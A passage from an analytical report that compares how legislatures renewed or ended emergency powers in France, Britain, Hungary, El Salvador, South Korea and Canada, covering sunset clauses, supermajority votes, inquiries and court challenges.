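Only 68 deputies took part in the May 2016 vote, including two who abstained. On 14 July Hollande announced that he would let the emergency expire on 26 July. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week parliament had voted for six more months. It is hard to blame deputies for that vote. Some of the other extensions were justified by upcoming sporting events or elections, which are weaker reasons because a country will always have one ahead.

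Under another safeguard in the 1955 Act, an extension lapses 15 days after the government resigns. French governments resign after national elections, so the emergency would have lapsed in the spring of 2017 and a new government would have had to ask for it again. When parliament extended the emergency in December 2016, it suspended this rule for those elections, which required the same majority as the extension itself.

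Parliament monitored the government's use of its powers, and the National Assembly's law committee published regular counts. By December 2016 it had recorded 4,292 searches and 612 house arrest orders. These had led to 61 criminal investigations connected with terrorism, 20 of them for terrorist conspiracy and most of the rest for speech that praised or encouraged terrorism. The searches also turned up several hundred weapons, and some may have disrupted plans that never reached a court. But a separate parliamentary inquiry concluded in July 2016 that the emergency had had an effect that quickly faded. After the first few weeks, the people the police wanted to surprise were expecting a search.

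The authorities also used emergency powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. They put more than 20 environmental activists under house arrest during the Paris climate summit of December 2015, and the highest administrative court upheld the orders it reviewed. Amnesty International counted 639 orders that kept individuals away from demonstrations between November 2015 and May 2017, 574 of which concerned protests against a new labour law.

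The renewals brought some changes. The government left warrantless searches out of the May 2016 extension because they had become less useful, but brought them back after the Nice attack. In December 2016 parliament set a 12-month limit on house arrest, though the minister could still extend it. The counts and debates never persuaded a majority to vote against an extension.

#### From emergency to ordinary law

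President Emmanuel Macron ended the emergency on 1 November 2017, after a law of 30 October put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Prefects could still have homes searched to prevent terrorism, but a judge now had to approve each search. The minister could still confine a suspect, but only to an area at least as large as a town, and could require the suspect to report to the police at most once a day. Prefects could also close places of worship for up to six months and set up security zones where police and private guards could search people.

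The government could fairly argue that the new powers were an improvement. They were narrower, most applied only to terrorism, and the police searched far fewer homes in the first years after 2017. But officials no longer needed an emergency to use them. The four main powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 2021, partly because of Covid, and then made them permanent. An emergency measure that began with a 12-day limit had become, in a weaker form, a normal part of French law in less than six years.

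### Why some renewals are routine

Research on temporary laws helps to explain why the American deadlines of 2015 and 2026 led to real arguments while most of the French ones did not. Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that the value of a sunset clause depends on evaluation, so legislators should decide in advance what the law is meant to achieve and have someone measure it before the law expires. France had good figures but no agreed test, so even a yield as low as 20 conspiracy investigations from 4,292 searches was not treated as failure.

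Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets usually give lawmakers better information. The secrecy around Section 215 supports her, since seven renewals passed before a leak revealed to the public what Congress was voting on. Antonios Kouroutakis makes a stronger case for sunsets in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), where he treats them as a way for the legislature to keep control over power it has lent to the executive, even if legislators learn nothing new. Lauenroth (2025) makes a similar argument in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* about the 2001 law that authorised force against those behind the September attacks. That law had no end date, and Lauenroth thinks a sunset would almost certainly have made it narrower and more accurate over time.

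That control matters only if enough legislators are willing to vote no. In France, a deputy who voted against an extension risked being blamed for the next attack, while voting in favour carried almost no political risk. American members were in a similar position until the bulk collection of phone records made voting yes risky too. In 2026, distrust of Trump's appointee had the same effect on Democrats. Members can also bargain over a renewal much more easily if they can amend it and vote on it separately than if leaders put it inside a defence bill.

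Renewal can also become routine because deadlines come too often. Three months is barely enough time to collect evidence, and a long series of short extensions wears down the people who oppose them. Longer intervals are also risky, because a government can do a great deal of harm in two years.

### Britain's three sets of powers

Britain had tried to solve this problem in its Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations about almost anything. Both houses must approve them within seven days, Parliament can amend them, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can then make new ones. Ministers have never used this power. In 2020 they relied instead on a new Coronavirus Act and on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had expanded in 2008 after the SARS outbreak.

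| | Coronavirus Act 2020 | Public Health Act 1984 | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main use during Covid | Sick pay, remote court hearings, eviction delays | Lockdowns and limits on gatherings in England | None |
| When Parliament votes | Every six months, in the Commons only | Within 28 days of urgent regulations, not counting longer recesses | Within seven days |
| When the measures end | After two years for most of the Act | On the date ministers write into the regulations | After 30 days |
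| Can members amend at that vote? | No | No | Yes |

The Coronavirus Bill passed the Commons in one day, 23 March 2020, without a recorded vote on the whole bill. Ministers had offered a two-year sunset clause. Under pressure from the opposition and some of their own MPs, they added a Commons vote every six months on whether the temporary powers should continue. If the government lost a vote, the powers had to end within 21 days.

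The Commons voted to continue the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and 484 to 76 in March 2021, and agreed to continue them without a recorded vote in October 2021. The first debate lasted 90 minutes. Members had to accept or reject all the temporary powers together, so a member who opposed the power to detain infectious people could vote against it only by also voting against protection for tenants. The Crown Prosecution Service later found that every prosecution under the Act that it reviewed in the first year was wrong.

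Even so, the reviews had some effect. Ministers dropped 12 provisions around the time of the March 2021 vote, and before the October vote they promised to give up the detention power. Most of the Act expired on schedule in March 2022. This is one of the clearer examples of a sunset clause that worked, though ministers needed the powers less and less by then.

The sunset did not apply to the rules most people remember. The stay-at-home order, shop closures and limits on meeting friends came from regulations under the 1984 Act. Health Secretary Matt Hancock signed the first lockdown regulations for England on 26 March 2020, the day after Parliament left early for Easter, and they took effect at once. The Commons approved them on 4 May, 39 days later, which was lawful because the recess did not count towards the 28-day limit for approval. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, both houses would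 have had to vote by the start of April.

Votes often came after the rules were in force. In September 2020 ministers published the "rule of six", which banned most gatherings of more than six people, less than an hour before it took effect. The Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, called the government's use of its powers "totally unsatisfactory". A large group of Conservatives threatened to rebel, and on the day of the Coronavirus Act's first six-monthly vote Hancock responded by promising that the Commons would vote on significant national measures before they took effect "wherever possible". The Act's deadline therefore gave MPs some influence over rules made under a different Act.

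#### Why ministers left the strict Act alone

The government said that it could not safely use the Civil Contingencies Act. Jacob Rees-Mogg, Leader of the House of Commons, told members in March 2020 that ministers had known about the virus early enough to pass ordinary legislation, so a court might rule that the conditions for emergency regulations were not met. The Act allows such regulations only when the need is urgent and existing law would be too slow or too weak. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 authorised the lockdown. This strengthens the government's argument, because ministers had another law they could use.

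A Commons committee was not fully convinced, arguing in September 2020 that ministers could have used the 2004 Act as a stopgap while Parliament took more time over the Coronavirus Bill. Convenience probably mattered too, since using the 1984 Act let ministers avoid a vote within a week, amendments from members and fresh regulations every month. Voting on new regulations every month would have been a burden in a two-year epidemic, especially when members could not safely meet, but Parliament had arranged to sit remotely by the end of April 2020 and to vote remotely in May.

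The 2004 Act can be used only as a last resort, a restriction with a flaw that its drafters may not have foreseen. If a looser law already covers the same emergency, the restriction gives ministers a legal reason to use that law instead. Stricter controls in the Act also give them more reason to avoid it.

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported on the government's pandemic decisions. It recommended more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers, through safeguards such as time limits and regular reports on how ministers use the powers. The time limits would work only if they applied to any order that closes businesses or keeps people at home, whichever Act ministers use to make it.

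## Hungary and El Salvador: legislatures that kept approving emergency rule

British ministers avoided their strictest emergency law because it would have forced them to keep going back to Parliament. The governments of Hungary and El Salvador had less to fear from such votes because in each country one party had the majority to win them all, and neither government had to jail legislators to get that majority. Hungary's government could rule by decree from March 2020 to May 2026, except for four and a half months in 2020. El Salvador has been under a state of exception, which suspends several constitutional rights, since March 2022.

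### Hungary's law with no end date

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and a small ally won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and at each of the next three elections. They used their first supermajority to write a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. On 11 March 2020 the government declared a "state of danger" over Covid, one of six kinds of emergency in the Fundamental Law at the time. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2022), a human-rights group, points out that only the government could declare or end this kind of emergency. Parliament's main check was that emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless it agreed to extend them.

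Later that month the government asked parliament to extend all its emergency decrees in advance, including those it had not yet written, for as long as the emergency lasted. Opposition parties were willing to grant the powers for a fixed period that parliament could renew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date* (2020). A deputy minister replied that nobody could say how many months the struggle would take. This was a weak objection, because parliament could have renewed the powers if the emergency outlasted the fixed period.

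The opposition delayed the bill by a week. Index's *Hungarian Coronavirus Act passes, granting Viktor Orbán unprecedented emergency powers* (2020) reports that the opposition blocked an accelerated procedure, which needed four fifths of the votes. Fidesz had only two thirds. On 30 March the bill passed under the normal procedure by 137 votes to 53.

Hungary's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* let the government suspend or depart from acts of parliament by decree. It also halted by-elections and referendums until the emergency ended. Parliament could withdraw its permission at any time, which the government cited as a guarantee. But the powers continued by default, and Orbán controlled the majority needed to withdraw them.

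The government ended the emergency, parliament repealed the law, and about 150 decrees lapsed on 18 June. This made some critics' earlier comparison of the law to Hitler's Enabling Act look excessive.

The repeal was less complete than it seemed, according to Amnesty International Hungary's *Detailed analysis of the Transitional Act's provisions on special legal order* (2020). On 16 June, parliament passed a separate transitional act that copied the broad decree power into Hungary's permanent disaster law, for use in any future state of danger. The act also expanded a lesser regime, the "state of medical crisis", which the government could declare for six months and extend indefinitely without parliament's approval. Restrictions under this regime at least had to meet the ordinary legal test of being necessary and proportionate.

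### From the pandemic to the war in Ukraine

The state of danger returned in November 2020 with the second wave of Covid. The government kept it in force after lifting most health restrictions, and it was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The constitution did not then allow a state of danger over a war abroad, so the government used the Covid emergency to deal with the war. Horváth (2026), in *Government by Decree*, counted 44 emergency decrees in the three months after the invasion and judged that at least two thirds of them clearly responded to the war. Some helped refugees find housing and work. He objects only to issuing those measures under an emergency meant for a virus, not to the measures themselves.

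On 24 May 2022 Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to allow the government to declare a state of danger because of a war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country. The government declared one the same day. A week later it ended the Covid emergency and carried 37 of the Covid decrees over to the new one.

In November 2022 Hungary tightened its rules so that a state of danger expired after 30 days unless the government won a two-thirds vote in parliament to extend it, for up to 180 days at a time. Previously, emergencies had continued by default. The government and its majority were the same before and after the change.

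The change made almost no difference to how long the emergency lasted, because parliament kept granting the full 180 days. Horváth compared three of the laws that authorised extensions and found their texts nearly identical, including a recurring statement that the war and its consequences "have not changed in the recent period". Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) reports that the last extension passed by 127 votes to 56 in October 2025. President Trump's 150-day tariffs had expired by default because many members of Congress preferred not to vote, whereas Fidesz members voted for an extension every six months.

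The Hungarian government argued that the war in Ukraine had brought refugees and economic disruption, which required quick decisions. This was reasonable in the spring of 2022, but by 2025 parliament had had three years to pass ordinary laws on refugees and energy prices. The government also undercut its argument about refugees by not counting Transcarpathia, a region of western Ukraine, as affected by the war. As a result, families from there could not get state housing, and several became homeless.

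### Decrees on sightseeing buses and strikes

Horváth counted 1,081 emergency decrees between March 2020 and the end of 2024, of which 455 departed from acts of parliament. He found at least a hundred with no clear link to Covid or the war. The table gives some of his examples.

| Date | What the decree did | Declared emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | Let local councils make their own rules on burning garden waste | Covid |
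| February 2022 | Restricted teachers' right to strike | Covid |
| January 2023 | Stopped Budapest from freeing taxi fares | War in Ukraine |
| April 2023 | Allowed "public hearings" without the public present | War in Ukraine |
| May 2023 | Cut the sales tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27 to 5 percent | War in Ukraine |
| December 2023 | Let a Catholic diocese cut down trees on school building sites | War in Ukraine |

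Some of these decrees were merely odd, but others helped the government against people resisting it. Residents had been using public hearings to oppose new battery factories. In April 2020, the government created a special economic zone in the town of Göd, where the council was opposing a large Samsung investment. The government published reasons for only 10 of the 1,081 decrees. In explaining the strike decree, it complained about "left-wing-affiliated trade unions" and did not say how limiting strikes would protect anyone from Covid.

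In Hungary, a decree of 3 February 2026 ordered courts to end cases over the "solidarity contribution", a tax that local councils pay to the state. Opposition-run Budapest was among the councils that had sued, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026). The Constitutional Court had earlier held that the tax was lawful only if the state followed a fair procedure, and that judges must be able to check this. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the decree removed this check.

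Emergency decrees also helped Fidesz somewhat in the 2022 election campaign. One lifted tax secrecy so that Orbán could write to parents who had received refunds. Another banned local referendums because of the pandemic, while the government held its own national referendum.

Mészáros (2024), in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary*, argues that the government used emergencies to expand its political power. Horváth's figures support a slightly milder view. Emergency decrees made up more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of Covid but less than a fifth for most of 2024, so the government used the power less as each crisis eased. But it never gave the power up, so officials who rarely need it can still use it when a city takes them to court.

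### How Hungary's emergency ended

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in the April 2026 election, according to Vidović (2026), in *Politička bomba u Mađarskoj, vratio se Viktor Orban*. Magyar, who had campaigned against Orbán's system, asked Orbán's outgoing government to extend the emergency, which was due to expire on 13 May, to the end of the month, but the government refused. At least 160 emergency decrees were still in force, and Magyar feared legal chaos if they all lapsed overnight, as Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) explains.

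The new parliament met on 9 May, set aside its normal procedure and turned the decrees into ordinary law by 190 votes to 6, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). The measures it kept in force included a break on loan payments for farmers hit by frost and a cap on fuel prices.

The expiry date ended the emergency, but only after voters had changed the government. It then put pressure on the new government, which had not issued the decrees. After six years, farmers and drivers relied on emergency measures, so it could not drop them all in one day. A law could avoid this problem by letting useful decrees run briefly after the emergency ends, as American law does for surveillance orders under Section 702.

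Hungary's parliament could be just as obedient in the next emergency. OSW's *Sto dni rządu Magyara* (2026) notes that Tisza also has the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. In June parliament raised the limit on bills passed by its fastest procedure from four to ten every half-year. The new government has used its majority largely to dismantle Orbán's system, but it could approve an emergency without any opposition votes.

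### El Salvador's 30-day emergency

In late March 2022, gangs in El Salvador murdered more than 80 people in a single weekend. President Nayib Bukele asked the Legislative Assembly for a state of exception, and it agreed in the early hours of 27 March, with 67 of the 84 deputies in favour.

El Salvador's constitution has some of the strictest written rules on emergency powers. It limits a suspension of rights to 30 days. The Assembly can extend the suspension only by a new decree, and only if the circumstances that caused it continue. Otherwise, the rights return automatically. Each vote needs two thirds of all deputies, not just of those present. The most serious measures, which let police hold a suspect without a lawyer and for 15 days instead of three, need three quarters.

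The Assembly has renewed the state of exception 57 times. The latest extension runs from 27 November to 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). The Assembly, which now has 60 seats, passed the previous extension with 57 votes, according to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026).

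Police and soldiers have arrested more than 90,000 people in a country of about six million. By the end of 2025, Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a Salvadoran legal aid group, had counted more than 400 deaths in custody. Bukele said in November 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Many detainees are still awaiting trial, and a 2023 law lets prosecutors try up to 900 defendants together.

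### The argument over lives saved

The main defence of the state of exception is that it has saved lives. The official murder rate was 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015, according to News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026). It fell to about 18 in 2021 and 1.9 in 2024, one of the lowest rates in the Americas. The government counted 114 days without a murder in Bukele's first 1,030 days in office, before the emergency, and 1,212 in the roughly 1,640 days from then to late September 2026.

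Murders in El Salvador fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024, or about a thousand fewer a year. That is far more than the number of people who have died in custody, even if the government were at fault in every case. Gangs had also extorted shopkeepers and bus drivers and killed people for crossing from one gang's territory into another's. Salvadorans who support the emergency therefore have some reason to think it serves their interests.

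Some of the credit is doubtful, though. The murder rate had fallen by more than four fifths before the emergency began. The US Treasury said in 2021 that Bukele's officials had secretly bargained with gang leaders to keep killings down, which Bukele denied. The official count also leaves out people the security forces kill in confrontations. The emergency probably still reduced murders, though by less than it is credited with, because murders had levelled off by 2021 and then fell very steeply.

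Human-rights bodies mostly accept that violence has fallen in El Salvador, but they object to the abuses under emergency rule and dispute that the country still has an emergency. Investigators have documented arrests based on anonymous tips or tattoos, beatings in prison, and families who hear nothing about detained relatives for months. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights concluded in 2024 that the conditions for suspending rights no longer existed and urged the government to restore them. Without emergency powers, the state could still prosecute gang members under ordinary law, which the Assembly made much harsher in 2022.

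Supporters answer that the gangs would regroup. The October extension was meant to preserve the security gains, according to News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026). Yet the constitution allows an extension only while the original circumstances continue, and the emergency began in response to a wave of murders. If a low murder rate also justifies keeping the emergency, no murder rate could end it. France's parliament had a similar problem after 2015, when it collected good figures but never decided which results would justify ending its state of emergency.

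### Why the votes did not work as a check

Both governments gained control of these votes in similar ways, first by securing the required majority. Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of 84 seats in 2021, exactly two thirds. Before the 2024 election, it cut the Assembly to 60 seats and adopted a counting formula that favours large parties. It then won 54 seats, or 90 percent, with about 70 percent of the vote. In 2018, Hungary's electoral system gave Fidesz and its ally two thirds of the seats with 49 percent of the party-list vote.

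Both ruling parties also took control of the courts that might have objected. On its first day, 1 May 2021, the new Salvadoran Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. When the emergency began almost eleven months later, no independent court could review whether the original circumstances still existed. Fidesz took longer, filling seats on Hungary's Constitutional Court until its majority had elected every member. In 2025 that court dealt with 24 challenges to emergency measures and decided none on the merits. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped 15 because the government had already repealed the rule in question.

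Renewal also carried little political risk. It is popular in El Salvador, where Bukele's approval is above 80 percent in most polls and he won the 2024 presidential election with about 85 percent of the vote. Many voters would see a deputy who voted no as defending suspected gang members. Orbán's extensions were less popular, but the decrees included popular measures such as cheaper fuel and tax relief for young mothers.

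Bukele's support is genuine, but people express it in a country where criticism has become dangerous. In a 2025 survey by the Central American University in San Salvador, a majority thought people who criticised the government were likely to suffer for it. That May, police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who investigated corruption for the human-rights group Cristosal, and two months later the group moved its staff abroad.

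The same majority removed the limits on Bukele's time in office. The judges the Assembly had installed ruled in September 2021 that he could run for a second consecutive term, although the constitution had long been understood to forbid it. In July 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3 and lengthened the term from five years to six. It could do this in one day because it had already scrapped the rule that two successive legislatures must approve an amendment. The emergency helped make Bukele popular enough to win the seats needed to change the constitution, though it gave him no legal power to change it himself.

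Hungary and El Salvador suggest that a 30-day limit and a two-thirds vote do not restrain a government that holds two thirds of the seats. They do not show that time limits and supermajorities are useless, because a government with 55 percent of the seats would have needed opposition votes in either country, and every six months under Hungary's stricter rules. Two countries are also too few to show whether emergencies generally weaken democracy.

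Requiring a larger majority would help only up to a point. Hungary's four-fifths rule on rushed bills delayed Fidesz in March 2020, and the same threshold for extensions would have given the opposition a veto over the emergency. In El Salvador, 57 of the 60 deputies make up 95 percent of the legislature. A threshold high enough to stop them would let three deputies block any emergency, including one declared in response to an earthquake or invasion.

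## South Korea in 2024 and Canada in 2022: two emergencies that ended within days

Unlike the leaders of Hungary and El Salvador, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea did not control the legislature. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, and by late 2024 they were cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. On 3 December he declared martial law, and the Assembly voted to lift it less than three hours later. Canada's government used its Emergencies Act for the first time in February 2022 and gave up the powers after nine days, though no vote had forced it to. Canadians have argued for nearly five years about whether the government had the right to use them.

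### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon appeared on television without warning at 10:23 p.m. He accused the opposition of paralysing the government and promised to "eradicate pro-North Korean forces", according to OPB's *South Korea’s lawmakers vote to lift president’s martial law declaration* (2024). South Korea was last under martial law around 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan took power.

At 10:40 p.m. the largest opposition party called an emergency session, and its leader, Lee Jae-myung, told members to get to the Assembly. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's party, also headed there and called for an end to martial law, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. Martial law took effect at 11 p.m. The military commander's first decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the press under military control.

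Police had surrounded the Assembly grounds. They let members through for about half an hour after 11 p.m. and then shut the gates again. Some members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old Speaker, Woo Won-shik. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight, and at 12:24 a.m. soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building, according to The Korea Times (2024). Members' aides piled furniture in the hallways to slow the soldiers down, while protesters outside blocked military vehicles.

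At 1:02 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers started to withdraw within the hour. Yoon did not respond publicly until 4:27 a.m., when he accepted the vote, and his cabinet lifted martial law minutes later. It had lasted about five and a half hours.

### What Article 77 requires

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law when he needs soldiers to meet a military threat or keep public order, but only in "wartime, war-like situations or other comparable national emergency states", in the translation quoted by International IDEA's *Parliament swiftly overturns president’s martial law decree* (2024). The cabinet must review the declaration, and the president must notify the Assembly. Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law* explains that he must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly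 members asks him to. He cannot veto the request, and there is no second chamber to delay it.

Article 77 sets no expiry date for martial law, so it continues until it is lifted. Ending it takes 151 votes, however many members are present. If the constitution had required two thirds of all members, or 200 votes, the 190 who voted that night could not have ended martial law, even unanimously.

When a government needs the legislature's votes to approve an emergency, requiring a majority of all members, not just those present, stops it from gaining by jailing opponents. In Seoul the opposition needed that majority to end martial law, so every member the soldiers kept out helped Yoon. If only the 192 opposition members had turned up, keeping out 42 of them would have left the opposition one vote short of the 151 it needed.

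The Reichstag could also cancel an emergency measure by simple majority, but the German president could dissolve the Reichstag first. South Korean presidents lost the power to dissolve the Assembly under the 1987 constitution. Article 77 of that constitution allows martial law to change the powers of the government and the courts but does not mention the legislature, so the decree banning the Assembly's activities had no legal basis. Yoon therefore could have prevented the vote only by force.

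### Orders that people did not carry out

The opposition supplied 172 of the 190 votes to end martial law, enough to win without the 18 from Yoon's party. About 90 of his party's 108 members did not vote. If his party had held 180 of the 300 seats, the same turnout rate on each side would have produced fewer than 140 votes, too few to end martial law. A president with a majority would probably also have had less reason to declare it, since he would not have been fighting over his budget.

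The members also needed time to assemble, and soldiers who were slow to obey gave them some of it. A colonel at the command that defends Seoul refused for about 40 minutes to clear the special forces' helicopters to enter restricted airspace, because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Another colonel testified that he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to the Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, testified that Yoon phoned him and ordered him to break down the doors and drag people out before enough members had gathered to vote, but Kwak did not do so. Yoon denied giving such an order and said he had meant martial law as a short warning to the country about the opposition.

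Some of this testimony needs caution, because officers who faced prosecution had good reason to stress their reluctance. But the Constitutional Court reached a similar view, attributing the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

The cabinet did much less to stop Yoon. He called 11 of its members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he told them of his decision without asking for their views. He failed to summon nine others or told them too late, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Indira Gandhi had bypassed her cabinet in much the same way. A court later found that the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, had even passed on an order to cut off power and water to critical news organisations, though nobody carried it out.

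A law cannot give soldiers the courage to refuse unlawful orders, and few legislators would want generals to decide which emergencies are real, because those generals could also refuse lawful orders. Article 77 made the soldiers' choice easier. Before the vote at 1:02 a.m., an officer had to judge whether the president's declaration was valid. Afterward, he knew that the constitution required martial law to end. Refusal also works only while a ruler needs many people to carry out his orders, and AI could reduce that need.

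In July 2025 the National Assembly changed the Martial Law Act to protect future votes on lifting martial law. Soldiers and police may no longer enter the Assembly grounds during martial law without the Speaker's permission, and members in custody have the right to attend a session on lifting it. The second rule would have mattered in India in 1975, when the government detained opposition members, though a government willing to do that might not let them out to vote.

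### Removal and criminal trials

The first attempt to impeach Yoon, on 7 December, fell short of the required 200 votes because most of his party left the chamber. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025, ruling that his declaration lacked legal grounds and had not followed the required procedure. Lee Jae-myung won the presidential election in June.

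Yoon has since received three prison sentences:

- In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld seven years for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying and then destroying the official proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist his arrest. This sentence is final.
- In February 2026 a court gave him life in prison for insurrection. He has appealed.
- On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced a 30-year sentence to 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, in about October 2024.

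The drone case is the most relevant to how a trigger should be written. Prosecutors accused Yoon of trying to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). If that is right, the requirement of war or something like it restrained him but also gave him a reason to make war more likely.

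### The convoy and Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's protests began over a January 2022 rule requiring truck drivers entering the country to be vaccinated against Covid. Hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa on 28 January and blocked the streets around Parliament. Protesters also blocked several crossings to the United States, including the busiest, the Ambassador Bridge in Ontario. Residents of central Ottawa endured horns, exhaust fumes and harassment for about three weeks. On 2 February the city's police chief said there might be no "policing solution".

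Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on 14 February 2022 under the Emergencies Act. Parliament had passed the Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act, which Trudeau's father, Pierre, had used as prime minister in 1970 after separatist kidnappings in Quebec. Police arrested nearly 500 people without warrants in 1970. Parliament wanted the 1988 Act to make this kind of response harder, so it set a demanding two-part test for declaring an emergency.

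The first part is a threat to Canada's security, which the Act defines using the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. In the convoy case, this meant the threat or use of "serious violence" against people or property for a political or ideological purpose. The second part is a national emergency, meaning an urgent and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians, is too much for a province to handle, and cannot be dealt with effectively under any other law. The cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that both parts are met, but it does not have to be certain.

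The emergency measures banned gatherings likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting trade or interfering with critical infrastructure. They let officials require towing companies to move trucks, with compensation. Banks had to freeze, without a court order, the accounts of people involved in the banned protests. The police passed on information about roughly 57 people and entities, and banks froze about 257 accounts, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Freezing a joint account could also cut off a spouse who had taken no part in the protests.

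Between 17 and 21 February, police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and removed 115 vehicles. It is hard to say how much of this the Act made possible. The frozen accounts and tow trucks probably helped in Ottawa, but police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge the day before the declaration, and two other Ontario crossings were clear by the day of the declaration.

### A vote after the streets were clear

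A declaration under the Act takes effect at once and expires after 30 days unless the government extends it with Parliament's approval. Within seven sitting days, the government must also ask both chambers to confirm the original declaration. If either chamber votes no, the emergency ends that day.

The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. Trudeau's Liberals had no majority, so they needed the votes of the New Democrats, a smaller party to their left. The Senate began its debate the next day, and some senators were openly sceptical. The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, before the Senate could vote, saying that the emergency was over. That was plainly true in Ottawa by then, but the timing also spared the government a possible defeat.

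### The compulsory inquiry

A Canadian government that uses the Emergencies Act must set up a public inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the inquiry must report to Parliament within 360 days. Few emergency laws have a similar requirement. The government cannot avoid the inquiry by ending the emergency early, although it does choose who leads it.

Trudeau's government chose Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, to lead the Public Order Emergency Commission (2023), which took in about 85,000 documents and heard 76 witnesses, including Trudeau and seven other ministers. Rouleau concluded that the cabinet had met the "very high threshold" in the Act. He said of this conclusion, "I do not consider the factual basis for it to be overwhelming," as quoted in CPAC's *The Commission's Report*, and added that reasonable and informed people could disagree.

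Rouleau also thought the emergency had been avoidable. He blamed a series of policing failures and governments at every level that could not "rise above politics", according to CTV News' *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*. Of his 56 recommendations, 27 were about policing and 22 about modernising the Act. One recommendation was to drop the definition of a security threat that the Act borrows from the intelligence law, which would make it easier for future governments to declare an emergency over a blockade.

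### Two courts that disagreed with the inquiry

Civil liberties groups and protesters had sued within days of the declaration. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency and that using the Act was unreasonable. He also wrote that he might have supported the decision if he had been in the cabinet's position at the time. According to Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024), Mosley held that the Act's own accountability rules, including the inquiry, were no substitute for judicial oversight.

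Three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026. They found little solid evidence of serious violence or threats of it, except at the Coutts, Alberta, border crossing, where police had seized 14 firearms. Prosecutors charged four men there with conspiracy to murder but won no convictions on that charge. The government argued that blocking vital infrastructure could count as serious violence to property because a blockade does as much harm as physical damage. The judges answered that this reading could apply to any protest that blocks a pipeline or a railway.

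The government's handling of advice also hurt its case. The intelligence service had found no threat to Canada's security as the law defines it, though the cabinet was free to disagree. The government's top civil servant asked for a second assessment on 14 February, but the government declared the emergency without waiting for it. The head of the national police had also written that the police had not yet used every available tool, but ministers did not hear her view at their crisis meeting on 13 February.

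The judges had much of this evidence only because of the inquiry. The challengers asked to use some of its documents and testimony, and the courts agreed despite the government's objections. So although Rouleau ruled in the government's favour, his inquiry helped the challengers win in court. Paul Daly, a legal scholar who assisted one of the challengers' lawyers, argues in *Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026) that the episode was "a local affair, not a national emergency".

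Rouleau and the judges agreed on most of the facts. They differed mainly over how much evidence of violence a cabinet needs before it acts. Rouleau gave more weight to how volatile the situation was, while the judges wanted evidence that bodily harm was likely and that ordinary law had failed. The judges' view seems closer to the text of the Act, since Parliament chose the words "serious violence" and most of the border blockades ended under existing powers. But the government fairly complains that ministers had to decide within days, and weapons turned up at one blockade. Its lawyers accuse the courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026).

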